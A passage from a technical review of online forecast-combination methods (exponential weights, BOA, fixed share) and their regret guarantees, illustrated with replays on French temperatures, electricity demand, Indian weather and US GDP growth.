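Pfitzner and colleagues varied how much of the past the rules could use. With a 60-day sliding window, for example, the weights depend only on roughly the latest 60 days. If regret behaves as the theory suggests, a longer window should reduce the error, and it generally did. BOA had the lowest RMSE at every window length they tried.

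Even with 60 days, all four rules beat both the plain average and the best expert in hindsight. The worst-case bound for that horizon would allow an excess of 14 °C² over the best expert.

The improvement was somewhat uneven, with a sharp drop in error for windows of about 360 days and slight rises around 300 and 600 days. Pfitzner and colleagues attribute this to the seasons: a window of about a year includes the same season last year, which is the most relevant data, while a slightly different length adds data from other seasons. Beyond about 600 days, extra data helped less.

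A long memory makes the rules slow to adapt to unusual days. In the mid-December episode at Chamonix, the two lowest quantiles were the only accurate experts, but every rule kept their weights close to zero because a few good days could not make up for the large losses of the previous months. A 500-day window made the weights much more variable but was still too long to fix this.

Those days add little to the measured regret, because the best fixed combination also forecasts them badly. Any fixed weights that suit all 1,250 days put little weight on a forecast that is usually much too cold. A forecaster who cares about such days needs a comparator whose weights can change, or experts that forecast only in the conditions that suit them.

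### Electricity: beating the best fixed combination

Regret against the best fixed combination can also be negative on real data. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* replays forecasts from Slovakia and France. The Slovakian data have 35 experts of unknown origin and cover 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007, and the results are for the hour from 11:00 to 12:00. The French data cover 15,360 half-hours over 320 days in 2007 and 2008 and have 24 experts: 15 versions of a regression model that the electricity company EDF used, eight versions of a more flexible statistical model, and one method that looks for similar days in the past.

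| Method | Slovakia, RMSE (MW) | France, RMSE (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the available experts | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single expert | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best convex combination | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights, best fixed η in hindsight | 30.5 | 0.718 |
| Same with gradient trick | 28.2 | 0.629 |

With the gradient trick, the mean squared error was about 7% lower than that of the best convex combination in Slovakia and about 15% lower in France. The percentages are approximate, because some experts do not forecast in every round and the scores of fixed combinations give less weight to rounds in which fewer of their experts are available. (The paper's text also gives 0.696 GW for the best French combination, where its table has 0.683.)

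The online rules could do this because their weights never settled. In Slovakia, they used the whole pool and kept shifting weight between experts as the experts' accuracy changed. Switching between experts could greatly reduce the error. A forecaster who knew the outcomes in advance and could switch between single experts up to 50 times in the three years would have had an RMSE of 23.1 MW. If the forecaster could choose any expert each day, the RMSE would have been 9.4 MW.

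Fixed share, a rule designed to compete with comparators that switch a limited number of times, moves a little weight back to every available expert after each round. In Slovakia, its best RMSE was 27.0 MW with two settings chosen in hindsight. When those settings were chosen during forecasting, its RMSE was 27.8 MW, only slightly better than that of exponential weights with the gradient trick.

### Settings chosen after the fact

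The learning rates in the last two rows of the table were also chosen in hindsight, and they are very different from those the theory recommends. For exponential weights with the gradient trick on the Slovakian data, the theory recommends an η of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the best value tried was 10⁻⁴, 5,000 times as large. With rates near the theoretical value, the weights hardly moved and the RMSE was about 31.3 MW, no better than the plain average. The French results show the same pattern.

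The theoretical rate is so low because the calculation assumes only that forecasts and consumption lie between 0 and 1,020 MW, which allows for errors as large as the country's peak demand. The resulting bound on the average excess is about 330,000 MW², roughly 400 times the mean squared error in the replay. Subtracting a reasonable baseline forecast and using the much smaller range of actual errors would raise the theoretical rate and lower the bound.

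Raising η by a factor of 5,000 without changing that assumption makes the bound about 2,500 times as large, by the formula for mistuned rates. The value of η that works best on these data has no useful guarantee under the assumptions used to derive the theoretical rate.

To find out how much choosing the learning rate in hindsight matters, the same study also tests running copies with different learning rates and following the best one so far. With nine candidate rates, the Slovakian RMSE with the gradient trick was 28.2 MW, the same as for the best rate in hindsight. With 25 candidates it was 28.4 MW. Both are below the best convex combination's 29.2 MW, so hindsight tuning does not explain the negative regret. However, the researchers chose the range of candidate rates for the Slovakian data somewhat arbitrarily. For the French data, they let the range expand automatically and report only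 a limited loss of accuracy.

Many earlier replays lack such a check. According to the electricity study, some used the theoretical rate, others reported only the best rate in hindsight, and others listed results for several rates without choosing one. Mallet and colleagues' ozone tests reported the best rate in hindsight, and the theoretical rates did poorly there too.

A learning rate that is too low can also hide the benefits of learning. The electricity study cites work on investment portfolios by Borodin and colleagues (2000), in which the online rules did not differ significantly from equal weights. It attributes this to a learning rate that was too low, so the best fixed portfolio may still have been better than equal weights.

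### Probability forecasts over India

The AdaWeather replay covers India in 2024 and 2025, with six lead times from 12 to 72 hours. Dhanuka and colleagues scored all forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. These are the average CRPS values over the whole country:

| Method | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|
| VT-MOS with the neural network as an extra expert | 0.503 |
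| VT-MOS | 0.515 |
| Neural network alone | 0.541 |
| Best single expert (FCN3, a machine-learned model) | 0.583 |
| Plain average | 0.699 |

VT-MOS, which averages over mixtures, had a CRPS 12% lower than the best expert's. It also beat that expert around each of ten large cities. The neural network had learned from past data which experts to rely on at each place. Adding it to the pool lowered the error a little further, so training a combiner in advance and adjusting weights online seem to pick up partly different information.

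Comparison with a method that competes only with the best single expert would show how much it helps to compete with mixtures. Dhanuka and colleagues tested such a method, Vovk's algorithm, but its results are hard to reconcile. Its CRPS over all of India was 0.537, far better than the plain average, yet it was worse than the plain average around each of the ten cities. At Delhi, for example, its CRPS was 1.055, against 0.885 for the plain average.

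They measured regret against the best fixed mixture only on a patch of 10 × 8 grid points, because finding that mixture for the whole grid took too much computation. The regret curves grow slowly and look logarithmic, as the theorem predicts. There are several reasons not to read much into this:

- The patch is the area of northern India where VT-MOS with the neural network beat the network alone by the most. Dhanuka and colleagues call it the hardest region for their method, but picking a region by the method's own results is more likely to flatter it.
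- The comparator mixes the five original experts, while the version with the lowest regret could also use the neural network. Some of its advantage comes from the larger pool.
- The curves compare each method with the mixture that was best over the full two years. At an earlier date, another mixture may have been ahead, so the regret at that date may be higher than the curve shows.

Dhanuka and colleagues also state that no online method can outperform the best fixed mixture in expectation. That would be right if each round were drawn independently from the same distribution, but the electricity results show that it need not hold for real series.

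### GDP growth with 1,000 experts

The worst-case guarantee is weakest when there are many experts and few rounds. Ballarin and colleagues combined 1,000 forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth over 48 quarters. Even with the best-tuned exponential weights, the bound guarantees only that the average loss will exceed the best expert's by no more than 27% of the largest possible loss.

The experts are echo state networks, a type of neural network in which most parameters are random and training adjusts only the output weights. Two networks with the same design can therefore give quite different forecasts. Ballarin and colleagues built 16 pools of experts from four network designs. In the simplest pools, the experts differed only in their random parameters. In others, they also had different settings for how long past inputs affect the network, how strongly training penalises large weights, or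 both.

The table shows the mean squared error for the network design with the most accurate combined forecasts. Errors are scaled so that always forecasting the average growth rate from the training period scores 1. A simple regression on the previous quarter's growth scored 0.758.

| Rule | Only random parameters differ | Both settings differ too |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0.737 | 0.967 |
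| Plain average | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Weights from recent errors | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 0.686 | 0.603 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Follow the leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |

Varying the settings made the plain average worse and the online rules better. About a fifth of the experts in the more varied pool had such a strong penalty that their forecasts were close to zero. The plain average still included them, while the online rules soon shifted to better experts.

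Follow the leader, which has no protection against bad sequences, had the lowest error in both columns. In the pools where only the random parameters differed, its error was at or below that of the best individual experts, so its regret was near zero or negative. But it was less reliable than the table suggests, because it did worse than the plain average in two of the 16 pools, with errors of 0.896 against 0.826 and 0.907 against 0.741. AdaHedge beat the plain average in all 16.

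With only 48 quarters, a few extreme ones could decide the result. Ballarin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a cap on large losses, and the performance of follow the leader and AdaHedge changed little. They also drew new pools of networks and got similar results. But all 16 pools forecast the same 48 numbers, so neither check adds economic history. Someone who chose from the seven combining rules and 16 pools after seeing the scores would probably overestimate how well the winner will do next.

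### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long noticed that the plain average of several forecasts is hard to beat, even with methods that estimate the best weights from data. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Splitting the error into approximation error and regret explains how a plain average can match or beat learned weights. The plain average has nothing to learn, but its equal weights may give a higher error than the best fixed weights. Learned weights lower the error only if this difference is larger than their regret.

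The best fixed combination is often only slightly more accurate than the plain average. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44, so the RMSE of the second is 20% higher, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The plain average has an error variance of 0.910. The best fixed combination puts a weight of 0.68 on the better forecast and has an error variance of 0.871, so its mean squared error is only about 4% lower.

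Estimating the weight from T past rounds adds roughly 0.871/T to the expected squared error, if the errors are independent over time. With fewer than about 22 rounds, this increase exceeds the gain of 0.039, so the plain average has the lower expected error. With nine weights to estimate and the same gain, breaking even would take about 200 rounds, or 50 years of quarterly data.

The traditional explanation of the puzzle stresses the error introduced by estimating the weights. Ballarin and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Elliott and Liao that puts more emphasis on the small gain from using the best weights. Under restrictions on the variances and correlations of forecast errors that are common in real data, the best weights may be hardly better than equal ones, even when they are known exactly. When the best weights do help substantially, they do so mainly by discarding some forecasts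 and averaging the rest. Elliott and Liao assume that the forecasts are unbiased, which need not be true of forecasts from machine-learned models or of deliberately low or high quantiles.

The replays fit the idea that discarding poor experts matters. The plain average did worst relative to the best expert when the pool contained very poor experts. In India, three of the five experts had a CRPS above 1 °C, and the plain average was 20% worse than the best expert. The varied GDP pools are a similar case. In the French temperature pool, the ARPEGE model had an RMSE of 2.27 °C before correction and 1.57 °C after. The online rules soon gave almost no weight to the experts with large biases.

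The size of the gain also explains why learning the weights helped so quickly for French temperatures. The best fixed weights beat equal weights by 0.48 °C². By the same rough calculation as above, with ten free weights and an error variance of 1.5 °C², it takes about 32 days for this gain to exceed the error added by estimating the weights. That agrees with the finding that a 60-day window was enough to beat equal weights.

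Equal weights do much better once the experts are more alike. Pfitzner and colleagues compared their rules with the method of the US National Blend of Models, which corrects each expert's recent bias and then weights the experts by recent accuracy. After the correction, the experts had similar errors, so the weights stayed close to equal. The method had an RMSE of 1.31 °C. In squared error, it achieved about 60% of the improvement that BOA with the gradient trick made over the plain average. BOA was still significantly better for 93.3% of pairs.

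The electricity data come closest to showing the forecast combination puzzle, in which a plain average is hard to beat. On the French data, the plain average beat the best single expert, although the comparison is not quite fair because that expert's score covers only the rounds in which it gave a forecast. Exponential weights without the gradient trick improved on the plain average by less than 1%, even with the best learning rate in hindsight. A rule designed to match the best single expert loses the benefit of averaging as it learns, so it may gain almost nothing over equal weights.

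With the gradient trick, the RMSE was 13% lower than the plain average's in France and 9% lower in Slovakia. Much of the gain in Slovakia came from changing the weights over time, which an analysis of the best fixed weights leaves out. Discarding poor experts does not seem to explain the Slovakian result, since the rule kept using the whole pool.

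## Use in working forecasting services

Météo-France has combined temperature forecasts with Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA) for several years. The weather models run first, statistical corrections follow, and BOA then combines the raw and corrected forecasts using only the last 60 days of data. Four times a day, the service computes a separate combination for each of 32 lead times at more than 2,500 stations, or over 320,000 combinations a day, according to *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2025). Pfitzner and colleagues report that combining the forecasts for all stations and lead times takes about one minute on the Météo-France supercomputer.

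Version 3.2 of the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models first estimates each expert's bias and subtracts it. From September to May, the estimate moves 2.5% of the way towards the expert's latest error each day, and from June to August it moves 5% of the way. About half the weight in the estimate therefore falls on the last 27 days, or the last 14 in summer. The system averages absolute errors in the same way and weights each corrected expert by the inverse of its average.

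This rule does not guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose one expert's errors are random in sign, and a second expert always errs in the same direction as the first but by twice as much. The weights stay near ⅔ and ⅓ however long the series, so the combined error is 4/3 of the better expert's error, and the squared error is 78% higher. The rule does well when the corrected experts are about equally good and their errors partly cancel.

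*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* tests the method in a replay under the operational conditions of the French electricity company EDF. Each day's forecasts had to be ready at noon for the next 48 half-hours, so the combination rules could learn from new outcomes only once a day. The replay shows that the method fits EDF's timetable, but not that EDF relied on the combined forecasts.

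Competitions also provide some evidence. Brégère and Huard cite a 2016 paper by Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec as an example of forecasters winning competitions with these methods. A win depends on the whole entry, including the quality of the combined models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule.

Daily use is also limited evidence of a method's accuracy. Several years of operation show that a method is affordable and reliable enough to keep, but if a service's error falls after it introduces a combiner, better weather models may be the reason. Measuring regret would require replaying every expert's stored forecasts.

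### What a fixed window costs

A forecaster with a 60-day memory loses the theory's main guarantee, that the average excess loss falls to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The simplest case to calculate is a forecaster who resets the weights every w rounds. If regret over w rounds is at most c√w, total regret over the T/w blocks is at most cT/√w. The average excess loss is then at most c/√w, a bound that does not shrink as T grows. With ten experts and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.139 for resets every 60 rounds and 0.056 for resets every 365.

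In return, the forecaster competes with the best expert in each block, which may differ from block to block. This matters when an expert's accuracy changes. Suppose an expert's daily loss is 0.2 higher than its rival's for 1,000 days, until an upgrade makes it 0.2 lower. The upgraded expert then takes another 1,000 days to catch up under a rule that compares total losses, but only 30 days under one that compares losses over the last 60 days.

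Fast adjustment can also save work. Pfitzner and colleagues point out that when a weather model is modified, a combiner, especially one with a sliding window, can shift weight away from the degraded forecasts until someone retrains the model's statistical correction. In their replay, however, faster adjustment reduced average accuracy somewhat.

A sliding window is not the same as a restart, though, and the bound above does not carry over to it. Suppose expert A loses 0 and expert B loses 1 every day for 182 days, after which they swap roles for 182 days, and so on. Either expert alone loses ½ per day on average. Here are the average losses of exponential weights with two kinds of memory:

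| Memory | Average daily loss |
|---|---|
| 60-day sliding window | 0.17 |
| 300-day sliding window | 0.83 |
| Restart every 300 days | at most 0.53 |

For most of each season, the 300-day window contains more days from the opposite season than from the current one, so the rule usually follows the wrong expert. With the 60-day window, it does so only for the first month after each swap. A milder version of the 300-day problem may explain the small rise in error for windows of around 300 days in the French temperature replay.

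### Competing with combinations that change

Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, adapts to change without discarding the past. After each round, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights as exponential weights does. Call the results vᵢ.
2. It sets each new weight to (1 − α)vᵢ + α/N, where α is a small number.

No weight can fall below α/N, so an expert with a poor record can regain weight quickly once its forecasts improve. With ten experts, α = 0.01 and η = 0.5, the upgraded expert in the example above would overtake its rival within about 70 days, even after 1,000 bad days.

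The comparator is now a sequence of weight vectors q₁, …, q_T. Let m be the total weight that this sequence moves between experts over the whole period. Switching from one expert to another adds 1 to m, and moving a tenth of the weight adds 0.1. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that fixed share with the best η and α satisfies

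regret ≤ √( ((m + 1)T/2) · (ln N + 1 + ln(T/(m + 1))) ).

The average excess tends to zero whenever m grows more slowly than T. The bound holds for losses that are linear in the weights, and the gradient trick extends it to changing combinations under other convex losses. The next table compares the average excess guaranteed with ten experts against different comparators.

| Rounds | Exponential weights against the best expert | Restart every 60 rounds against the best expert in each block | Fixed share against the best sequence with four switches |
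|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.139 | 0.147 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 0.139 | 0.0062 |

Over 1,000 days, the guarantee for fixed share is no better than that for restarts, although it allows switches on any day. Over long periods, it is better. Restarts could also use longer blocks as T grows, but each switch can ruin a whole block, so the best block length gives a bound of order m^(1/3)·T^(2/3), compared with roughly √(mT) for fixed share.

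Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also bound regret on every stretch of at most τ rounds. With fixed share tuned for such stretches, the bound is √((τ/2)·ln(eNτ)), which no method can improve by more than logarithmic factors. For ten experts and 60 rounds, this limits average regret to 0.25 per round. Because η and α then stay the same however long the series runs, the bound on average regret over the whole series no longer tends to zero either.

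The forecaster rarely knows in advance how often the best expert will change. For forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, Sancetta (2005), in *Forecasting Distributions with Experts Advice*, runs several versions of the algorithm with different switching rates and mixes them according to their past performance. Under log loss, regret against a sequence that switches four times among ten experts in 1,250 rounds is at most 38, or 0.03 per round, if the switching rate is right. Mixing 20 versions adds at most ln 20, or about 3, to the regret of the best one.

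Fixed share gives moderate gains on recorded data. Besides the Slovakian results described earlier, the electricity study found that fixed share lowered the RMSE on the French data by about another 5% compared with exponential weights, with settings for both methods chosen in hindsight.

### Experts that are sometimes missing

A service still has to issue a forecast when one of its experts is unavailable. If the combiner rescales the remaining weights, as described earlier, the comparator must do the same. Write aₜ for the share of the fixed combination q that belongs to experts available in round t. The usual guarantee then bounds

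Σₜ aₜ × (forecaster's loss − loss of q rescaled to the available experts).

Each round counts in proportion to the share of q's weight held by available experts, so a round with half of that weight missing counts half as much as a full round, and a round with none of q's experts available doesn't count. Average error therefore splits simply into approximation error and regret only if all of q's experts are always available.

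Comparing experts by their average error can also mislead, because the experts may not have forecast on the same days. In the Slovakian data, some good experts gave no forecast on days when all the available experts did badly. The best single expert had an RMSE of 30.4 MW on the days it covered. Even with full hindsight and up to ten switches between experts, a forecaster who had to cover every day would have had an RMSE of 32.1 MW. In the French data, the experts were more active on difficult days, which made them look worse.

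Leaving out experts can reduce error. In their second paper, Pfitzner and colleagues address the problem seen at Chamonix, where BOA had given almost no weight to the low quantiles before the few days on which they were right. They let four of the five quantiles "sleep", or stay out of the pool, by default. Gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method, predict BOA's error for each station and lead time from features such as the disagreement among experts. The two low quantiles join the pool if BOA's predicted error is at least 0.5 °C too warm, and the two high quantiles join if it is at least 0.5 °C too cold.

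An expert that is inactive on ordinary days accumulates no losses then, so it keeps enough weight to affect the forecast when it becomes active. At the same 33 stations, the RMSE fell from 1.24 to 1.21 °C, below the 1.23 °C of the best fixed combination. The regret against that combination was therefore about −0.05 °C² per day. The error exceeded by only 5% of forecasts fell from 2.53 to 2.46 °C.

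The improvement was uneven, with the new method significantly better than the best fixed combination for 31.3% of the pairs of station and lead time and significantly worse for 23.1%. Pfitzner and colleagues chose the 0.5 °C threshold and the settings of the trees on data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period had ended. This avoids tuning on the test data, but nobody could have made those choices when the test period began, a problem that a live trial would avoid.

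### Outcomes that arrive late

Services often have to issue a forecast before they know the outcome of the previous one. For example, nobody can score today's 72-hour forecast until two more daily forecasts have gone out. For the British households, whose readings arrive 48 half-hours late, running 48 separate combiners multiplied a √T regret bound by √48.

That factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich with proving in 2002 that separate copies of an optimal rule are optimal for a fixed delay. Suppose the experts' forecasts and the outcomes stay the same within each block of 48 half-hours. The forecaster learns nothing about a block until it ends, so each block is like one round with 48 times the loss. The regret is therefore 48 times what it would be for a series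 of T/48 rounds.

If delays vary, the forecaster can use any copy that isn't waiting for an outcome and create a new one only when all are waiting. Joulani and colleagues prove that this keeps the same kind of guarantee, with the number of copies set by the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once.

They also show that delay does much less harm when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The delay then adds an amount on the order of the number of outstanding outcomes to the regret, rather than multiplying it. For a series as long as the French electricity replay, with 24 experts, 15,360 half-hours and losses between 0 and 1, the usual bound on regret against the best expert is 156. Multiplying this bound by √48 gives 1,082, while adding 48 gives 204.

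This difference may help explain why Brégère and Huard did much better with a single combiner that used day-old weights. Each of the 48 separate combiners learns from one outcome a day, while the single combiner learns from all 48. Its weights are out of date, but this matters little if they change slowly. In the worst case, 48 rounds of learning move the weights by an amount of order 48η, which adds about 48ηT to the regret. Lowering η to compensate brings the bound back to order √(48T), so a single, slower combiner can match the regret rate of the separate combiners. Brégère and Huard report that experiments in Gaillard's thesis led to a similar conclusion.

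### Forecasts that change the outcome

Electricity demand, unlike weather, can react to forecasts. Brégère and Huard note that a supplier could use forecasts for groups of customers to adapt its offers and manage demand. The regret bounds still hold, because they cover every sequence of outcomes. But the comparator's loss on the recorded outcomes is no longer the loss the supplier would have had by following the comparator.

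Suppose a supplier asks customers to use less whenever it forecasts more than 95 MW. Demand is 85 MW after such a request and 100 MW without one. Expert A always forecasts 100 MW and expert B always forecasts 86 MW. If the supplier follows A, demand is 85 MW, so A's squared error is 225 and B's is 1, and the regret against B calculated from these errors is 224 per round. But if the supplier had followed B, it would have made no request, demand would have been 100 MW, and the squared error would have been 196, only 29 less per round than from following A.

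*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) calls this second comparison policy regret. It is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss the forecaster would have incurred by following the comparator from the start.

No rule can guarantee sublinear policy regret if outcomes may depend on the entire past. Arora and colleagues prove this for a player who chooses one action per round, possibly at random. Let A be an action that the player chooses first with probability p above zero. If the player starts with A, every action loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise every action loses 0. The player's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while always playing a different action would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round.

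Sublinear policy regret is possible if the outcomes depend only on the current choice and the last k choices. The player keeps each choice for a block of b rounds, then gives the average loss over the block to an ordinary learning rule. Only the first k rounds of each block reflect choices from earlier blocks, which adds at most kT/b to the regret. The learning rule makes T/b choices that each count b times, so a √T regret bound grows to order √(bT). Setting b in proportion to T^(1/3) makes both terms grow like T^(2/3).

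The average excess then shrinks like T^(−1/3) rather than T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, it is 0.01 after a million rounds instead of 0.001. For ten years of daily forecasts, b would be about 15 days, so the supplier would update its weights only twice a month. It would then respond more slowly when an expert improves or gets worse, although the 60-day window is meant to speed up that response.
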